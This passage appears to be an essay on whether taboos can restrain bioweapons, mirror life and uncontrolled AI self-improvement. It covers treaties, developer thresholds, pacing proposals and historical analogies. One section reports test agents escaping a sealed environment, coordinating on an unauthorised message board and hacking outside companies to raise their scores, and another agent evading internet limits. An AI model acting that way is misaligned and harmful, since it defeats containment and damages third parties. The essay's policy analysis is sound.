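
The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of three governments that kept its official copies. Within about two years of signing, it was greatly expanding its work on biological weapons and had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson, who had done much to bring about the American renunciation, thought this explanation plausible in the 1980s. He went to Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, had defected to Britain and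 described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

Soviet leaders publicly upheld the taboo for almost twenty years while breaking it. They never argued that germ weapons were legitimate, and their firm denials suggest that the norm was in one sense very strong, though it didn't stop the work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which let them think of their own programme as defence. The treaty may even have made the weapons more attractive, since a secret violator has a bigger advantage when everyone else complies.

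The American record was much better but not perfect. *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, an opinion piece in Arab News, accuses both superpowers of cheating and reports that the CIA kept a secret cache that included 100 grams of dried anthrax. Richard Helms, who led the agency at the time, told the Senate's Church Committee that he had known of Nixon's decision to destroy the stocks. The cache was a small leftover rather than a weapons industry, but it stayed hidden for about five years.

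A germ weapons programme is also easier to hide than a chemical arsenal. It can fit inside a vaccine factory, and the part that uses AI might leave no trace outside a computer.

### Purpose, assistance and tools

The convention already forbids states to design biological weapons with AI, because design is part of development. It also obliges governments to prohibit the same acts by people under their jurisdiction, and in 2004 the Security Council required all states to outlaw such work by terrorists and other private groups. Nearly everyone condemns trying to start an epidemic, and using a chatbot to do it makes no moral difference. The existing taboo therefore covers malicious uses of AI without any campaign to extend it. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot see a user's purpose, since a nursing student, a vaccine researcher and a would-be murderer may all type the same question.

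A taboo on giving assistance would have to work on AI companies, which mean no harm. The rule would be that a decent developer does not release a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon. The public would probably be furious with a company whose model had helped an attacker, but until an attack happens, the rule has no clear boundary. Any model with knowledge of biology can explain how infections spread, as a textbook does, and only specialists can judge when an explanation becomes serious help.

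A full taboo, under which even raising the subject seems wrong, would also hinder prevention. To find out whether a model would help an attacker, somebody has to ask it the questions an attacker would ask.

Stigma fits design tools worst of all. Scientists use AI to predict the shapes of proteins and invent new ones for vaccines, drugs and antivenoms. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design mentions in *Responsible AI in Protein Science* that its director, David Baker, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. The same software might help someone design a toxin. Campaigners could make it shameful to own landmines because landmines have no respectable civilian use. They could not do that with tools used in Nobel-winning research, and trying would alienate the scientists whose help they most need. Rules can limit how people share and use these tools,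 but they will look more like laboratory safety rules than a taboo.

### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists have adopted such rules before. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, a technique then about two years old. As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety barriers for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing a few that seemed too dangerous.

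In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines for the scientists it funded, who could lose funding if they broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

Asilomar produced a working rule quickly because there were few laboratories and most depended on the same funders. The participants also had a strong interest in showing politicians that they could regulate themselves. But they did not make the technique taboo. Officials relaxed most of the restrictions within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

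The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was recruiting molecular biologists for Biopreparat. Those recruits did not publish their work or depend on American grants, so a rule among open laboratories did not constrain them.

### What protein designers promised

In March 2024, protein designers published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), the nearest successor to Asilomar in AI. It came out of a safety meeting that Baker's institute held in October 2023. More than 90 researchers had signed by launch day, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024), and 186 had signed by April 2025, including scientists at Chinese, European and Japanese universities. GeekWire noted that the early signers did not include researchers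 from Google DeepMind, which made the best-known protein prediction program. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by 2025.

The signatories made ten voluntary commitments. The most concrete is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also promised to look for risks in their software before releasing it, to limit the release of tools whose risks they cannot resolve, and to report concerning research. They agreed to avoid work "likely to cause overall harm", but each scientist decides what that covers. The statement sets no penalty for breaking these commitments.

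The statement was partly a defence of the field. The signatories declared that the benefits of current tools far outweigh the potential harm, and warned against exaggerating risks to justify limits on open science. They may well be right, but no taboo has ever been founded on a declaration that a technology is mostly good. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a supporter. According to DailyAI, he wanted governments to control the machines that synthesise proteins and leave AI research alone.

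Another group, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, does mention a sanction. Its ethics statement makes following its principles a condition of remaining in good standing in the field. Loss of standing matters much less to a scientist working in secret than to one who needs colleagues.

Some developers have gone beyond promises and left dangerous data out of their models' training. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of a very wide range of species, but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The company EvolutionaryScale had earlier filtered some viral data out of the public version of its protein model, ESM3. These developers made their decisions individually, without signing an agreement. Other developers can include the data without penalty, and a skilled user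 may be able to add it by training a public model further.

Omitting the data also shows how hard it is to separate a forbidden use from a good one. In September 2025 a team that included Brian Hie, one of Evo's creators and a signatory of the protein design commitments, reported using Evo models to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria. The team hopes that such viruses can treat antibiotic-resistant infections, which most people would consider a medical use.

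### Checking orders for DNA

A design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, which is why the protein designers so strongly emphasize screening DNA orders. In 2009, several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check the requested sequences and the customers. Members pay for these checks themselves, while competitors outside the group can skip them and charge less.

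Governments have been slow to remove that advantage. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, and those who didn't risked losing their funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the rule within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law.

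AI may also make screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that some screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team warned suppliers before publishing and helped them fix most of the problem. Experts at a *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* that January had already listed screening that can withstand AI among their main recommendations.

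Screening can work even if customers feel no shame, but it needs a norm among suppliers that filling an order without checking it is disreputable. There are few enough suppliers to watch.

### Mirror life

The most deliberate attempt to create a new taboo in biology concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each main kind. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which last longer in the body and are useful in drugs. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise it, so it might infect many species and spread largely unchecked.

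In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working on a mirror cell before she changed course, Common Dreams reports. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build such cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

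Their warning spread quickly through scientific institutions:

- In early 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an entreaty that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it to be safe.
- In June 2025 the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee told a conference in Paris that such research "should not be pursued".
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.
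- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.
- In July 2026 the United States classified making mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support.

Only the American rule has much force. Under an executive order of May 2025, scientists who break the government's rules on dangerous research can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order mostly doesn't cover privately funded scientists, and neither does any treaty. Ireland found that several American funders had refused to support work towards mirror life, but Britain's main research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

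Mirror life should be easier to give up than nuclear weapons were, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Nuclear weapons already existed when scientists raised the alarm, and they gave their owners a strategic advantage. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and by most accounts they would have little use. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that chemists may be able to make enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. In this respect mirror life resembles blinding lasers, which armies could easily do without.

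Scientists still disagree about which research should be off limits. Some think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's protein-making machinery. Others want to use one to make drugs outside living cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, told Ireland that scientists should start by renouncing work that leads directly to mirror life and argue about the rest later. The cloning treaty failed after many governments held out for a wider ban, which suggests he is right.

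The danger is partly conjecture, because nobody can fully test how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one. According to Ireland, the evidence that it would evade immune systems is less certain than the evidence that most antibiotics would fail. Fady wants laboratories to test the immune question safely now. A finding that immune systems cope well would weaken the case for a taboo, and the 2024 warning explicitly allowed for this possibility.

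AI matters here because it could bring mirror life closer. The 38 scientists found some reassurance in thinking it was at least a decade away, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten that considerably. The Soviet experience raises a second worry, that a state might develop mirror life in secret. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to commit itself not to make mirror life even if it suspects others of trying. That would rule out suspicion of a rival as a justification, which is how Alibek's colleagues excused their work. The commitment is also in the country's own interest, because an organism that infects everyone is useless as a weapon to any country that wants to survive.

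### Developers' thresholds and a trial of novices

AI companies have written rules about how much biological help their models may give. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to define unacceptable risks and not to release a model if they could not control those risks. Anthropic requires stronger protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

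In May 2025 Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In Anthropic's test, people's written plans for obtaining a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high when they had the model as when they had only the internet. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The protections include training models to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous answers.

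The companies set these thresholds and can change them. Until recently, a company that broke its promise risked only embarrassment. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety rules, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but each company still chooses its own threshold. A company can close the account of a user who asks for forbidden help, but this doesn't stop people who run a downloadable model on their own computers.

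*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they did not make a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI companies' classifiers were off, so blocked answers cannot explain the results.

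Four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the people using AI found it less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

This null result is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also got further through most of the steps. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,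 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with modest help or none, and makes a very large effect unlikely for the people and models tested.

The trial does not show that the companies' caution was unwarranted. Participants had access to Claude Opus 4, the model that had worried Anthropic, but Anthropic had tested written plans, while Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work. A model can greatly improve a plan without teaching anyone the practical skills to carry it out, such as keeping cells alive. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most capable models. Models have improved since. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold,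 which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

The case for a norm against AI assistance therefore relies more on forecasts of harm than on actual injuries, as the campaign against blinding lasers did. But this norm requires a bigger sacrifice, because AI companies compete to sell models that are good at biology.

### People whom shame does not reach

Stigma restrains those who care what others think of them, such as states that want allies and trade or scientists who want colleagues and grants. A lone attacker who hopes to kill strangers may want none of these, and may choose biological weapons because people find them horrifying.

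Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-known example. In the early 1990s its members, some of them trained scientists, tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The attempts failed, and in 1995 the sect killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with sarin instead. The difficulty of making biological weapons protected its earlier targets, and people fear that AI will reduce that difficulty.

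The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins broke the taboo despite having spent his career among people who shared it.

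Shame can still influence the people around an attacker. A supplier may refuse an order, a colleague may report odd behaviour, and a company may withhold an answer. These people have reputations to protect, and most would be horrified to have helped. But refusal has to be nearly universal, because an attacker needs only one supplier who agrees or one model that answers.

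## Uncontrolled self-improvement of AI systems

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Uncontrolled self-improvement would go further: AI systems would improve themselves or build their successors without effective human approval and oversight. No company says it wants this, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it. A taboo would have to form before anyone does, as the ban on blinding lasers came before their use. But armies had little interest in blinding lasers, whereas AI companies openly compete to automate as much of their research as they can.

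### Where supervision ends

To make a new model, researchers think of improvements, write code and test the ideas in small experiments. They then start pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, which runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months. After further training, they test the model and decide what to do with it. AI systems can take over some of these jobs while people keep the rest.

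Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models do research that produces better models, which then do better research. People can remain part of this loop, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses the term "full recursive self-improvement" for the case in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's models can't do it but may be able to soon.

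Many cases fall between supervised automation and no human involvement. Suppose a model designs a new training method and writes the tests for it, and an engineer with no independent way to judge the method approves it because it passed. Whether her control was effective depends on how much she understood, which is very hard for anyone else to check.

### What each statement would forbid

In March 2024, 24 experts signed a list of five red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and some British government officials also signed.

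The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Its first red line rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". A developer could break this rule by building a system that was able to improve itself without them, even if it never did so. Human approval alone would not be enough, because a person would also have to help.

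The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. They also wanted countries whose rules fell short to lose access to world markets. Chinese officials who met them the next day expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to anything. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated that developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines.

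Two larger appeals followed in 2025. In September more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The signatories left the choice of limits to governments, though the organisers gave self-improvement without human authorisation as one example. In October the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The call's signatories, more than 50,000 according to the AI Safety Newsletter, ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. The ban would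 cover superintelligence whether people or machines did the research behind it.

The next statement came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 ("frontier" means the most capable models). Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that the employees described every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They proposed no ban, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause either.

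The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. A copy of the list saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. This suggests that some thought it risky to ask for a slower pace, even alongside their own bosses. By 2 August the list had grown to 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

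In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

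Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not limit self-improvement, which happens inside the company before a model is released.

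Amodei did not propose a prohibition until 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American law. One was "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After training a more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

The strictest rule came from scientists and officials who mostly had no power over the leading companies. Signatories closer to the work proposed to forbid less. People who run AI laboratories may better understand what is practical, but they also have more to lose from a prohibition.

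### What developers reward

One of OpenAI's main public goals is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Gizmodo, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by then the company might have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working with its own researchers. Pachocki helped set this goal and also signed the request for tools to slow the process down. The two are compatible, since he may want to automate research only as fast as everyone can do it safely. However, OpenAI has not announced a target date for the tools, as it has for the automation.

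Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code it merges into its systems. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact numbers are somewhat doubtful, but such a steep rise is probably not all error. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that month that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

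Governments that break a weapons taboo tend to hide it. Iraq and Syria denied using gas, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat for an outbreak caused by an anthrax leak. AI companies, by contrast, announce how much of their research they have automated, because the figure impresses investors, customers and the engineers they want to hire. Anthropic may also intend its figures as a warning, but readers can take them as advertising.

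Stigma threatens people's standing, but standing in AI comes largely from building the most capable model, and companies that automate their research expect to build it sooner. A researcher who refused to take part might keep her friends' respect but would probably produce less than her colleagues. He Jiankui expected admiration when he announced that he had edited human embryos, but he was sentenced to prison. AI researchers who automate their own field have good reason to expect admiration, and so far they have received it.

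Competition has also weakened promises companies had already made. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would have to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Some journalists and safety advocates criticised the change, but Anthropic suffered no obvious loss of business, and its chief executive was leading the call for restraint seven months later.

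Amodei thinks prestige can also encourage caution. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI did match the promise on evaluators very quickly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. He also points out that by racing to the front in order to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race on capability.

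This mechanism seems best at spreading practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report or giving an evaluator access. It would have to be much stronger to make a company give up the research method it expects to decide who wins the competition.

### Fourteen days as a bright line

Full automation would probably arrive by small steps. A model that finishes an engineer's lines of code may later write whole programs, then run experiments, and then propose them. Each step saves time, and none obviously removes people from control. An engineer may spend months approving work she no longer understands, and nothing about it would look unusual.

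A waiting period at least sets a date that people can check. Under Anthropic's rule, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the company will not use any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. On 5 March an engineer asks the model to find a bug in the code for training its successor, which clearly breaks the rule. On 6 March she asks it for a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. That could count as safety research, but a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful researcher. The company could also claim that one stage of training remained and use the unfinished model in the meantime. Or it could decide that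 the model was cheaper than the last one but no more capable, and then the wait would never begin.

Nobody outside the company could tell that any of this had happened, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to answer customers or to design the next model. The evidence would be the company's own records of who had asked the model to do what.

Employees could see if a company crossed the line, and so could evaluators working inside it if they could read those records. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The records that would show a breach are also full of those secrets. A law could give inspectors a right to see the records, as the Chemical Weapons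 Convention does for chemical plants, but at present the companies decide who sees them.

A company could also obey the rule and keep the loop running, because its previous model could go on doing research during the wait. Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay.

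Amodei likens the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said it could grow longer over time. The purpose is sensible, but the wait is useful only if testers can find a dangerous flaw in two weeks and the company acts on what they find.

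The 14-day rule is clear because it leaves out most of what people fear. The Beijing scientists' rule covers what people fear much better, but an inspector would have to judge what a system could do and how much a person had really helped. Governments could instead limit the computing power used for training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines this idea. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the ability to halt AI development worldwide. A limit on computing power would be the easiest of these rules to police, because leading companies need many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and come from few suppliers. But it would restrict a training run designed by people just as much as one designed by a machine.

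### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a formative shock

Pictures of Hiroshima and fallout from the Bravo test helped turn people against nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent in AI so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could break into computers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents tried to improve their scores by escaping from a sealed test environment, reaching the internet and hacking at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models.

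METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had coordinated it through an unauthorised message board. Amodei wrote that the agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

The incident shook the people closest to it. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, after another agent had got round limits on its internet access. Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for writing his first essay and urged every leading AI company to behave as if it had itself caused the incident. The sponsors of three state laws on AI safety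 called such incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The break-in probably made both agreements easier to reach, though neither would have been surprising without it, since AI was advancing very fast and Trump was already meeting President Xi Jinping.

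None of these measures forbids self-improvement. The accord is voluntary, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that a single company backing out of voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. Having a channel for reporting accidents implies that accidents will continue. OpenAI resumed its largest run within weeks of the first pause, which suggests that it saw a security problem to fix before continuing.

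The break-in also did not involve self-improvement, since the agents attacked companies to do well in a test, not to build a successor. People who were horrified by it therefore had good reason to want stronger barriers around AI agents, but less obvious reason to object to automated research. The argument connecting the two is that a loop of self-improvement could make agents like these far more capable before anyone had corrected their behaviour. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though nobody was hurt in the July break-in.

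The employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it had probably been circulating for some time, since it had more than 1,100 signatures on the first day. The people who wrote it were already worried about automated research and saw the break-in as confirmation.

### Trump, the sceptics and those who want a full ban

Any country that leads in AI is a critical state for a norm against self-improvement. Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that strict rules could let China catch up. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto Romero, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's first essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Each side can cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

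Amodei answers that America's lead leaves room for caution. Yet he estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that one American company is at most a few months ahead of the next. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a sizeable part of the American lead, and several a year could use up all of it. He wants to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. These restrictions may help to persuade Congress, but they give Beijing a reason to treat the whole proposal as hostile.

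American policy could change. The Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections of November 2026. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, these victories and public worry have made safety laws more likely. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

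Others doubt that a runaway loop is near enough to need a rule. Writing code is only part of research. If AI systems did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast, then stop accelerating until machines took over the remaining fifth. Researchers must also wait for experiments, which compete for a limited supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four AI companies to see whether more research labour could make up for a lack of chips. Their two models pointed to opposite answers.

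This uncertainty weakens the case for a permanent prohibition more than the case for a waiting period. A company that waits will lose some time if the self-improvement loop never accelerates, but governments may have very little time to make a rule if it does. Supporters of a taboo would still have trouble making people horrified by something that many experts think may not happen.

A strong stigma could also do harm. The same models that improve AI can look for flaws in AI systems, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If automated research became shameful, companies might hide it, and outsiders would lose the figures that now show how fast it is growing. Evaluators must also ask models to improve themselves, under controlled conditions, to learn whether they can. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects instead that Amodei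 would give officials control over AI without explaining who would control the officials, and that complicated rules would protect companies that can afford lawyers.

On the other side, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two camps could agree that no model should build its successor unsupervised. But supporters of a ban fear that only slowing AI development would make it look respectable, much as opponents of all cloning feared that a treaty banning only the cloning of babies would seem to approve research on embryos.

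### Nuclear physics and cloning as precedents

Because nobody has yet stopped self-improving AI, people on both sides argue by analogy with other technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

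A taboo on AI self-improvement would have to apply to research, because a system that improves itself is already in use once it works. This makes the nuclear taboo a poor model, since it restrains only the use of weapons. Governments went on building them by the thousand, and a country can own a bomb for decades without exploding it. The attempts to control nuclear research before and just after the first bombs are a better comparison.

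In 2015, Katja Grace studied one of these attempts, by the physicist Leó Szilárd, who saw early that a nuclear bomb might be possible and urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Hatz reports that Grace found his success limited or ambiguous at best, although his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship. A group in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to wait and published its results in April 1939. Szilárd was dealing with only a handful of laboratories and people he knew personally, but a single refusal defeated his first plan.

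After the war, American officials proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, first in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and then in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the shock of the bomb made such ideas respectable between 1944 and 1951, though they would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. They also conclude that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's combination of a shared slowdown and tighter chip controls is open to the same objection, which the *Global Times* has already made.

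Grace draws a more hopeful lesson from cloning. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people have slowed or hardly pursued, including human cloning and genetic modification of people. She observes that many countries left these alone without any explicit agreement, even though they might have benefited from them. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, has collected similar cases as "resisted technological temptations". These examples show that people don't always build whatever they can.

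We learn less from these cases about how to stop something that powerful companies want. Grace acknowledges that some of the weapons on her list may not be useful. Few people wanted a cloned child, early attempts would probably have killed many embryos and babies, and a scientist who tried could expect disgrace. None of this is true of automated AI research. Cloning also has a clear threshold, because everyone can agree on whether a doctor has put a cloned embryo into a woman's uterus.

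*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, uses game theory to model AI development as a race. Each company and country does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would be safer if everyone slowed down. The paper compares AI with past arms control on eight points, including military value, the difficulty of inspection and the lack of substitutes, and finds AI harder to restrain on all of them.

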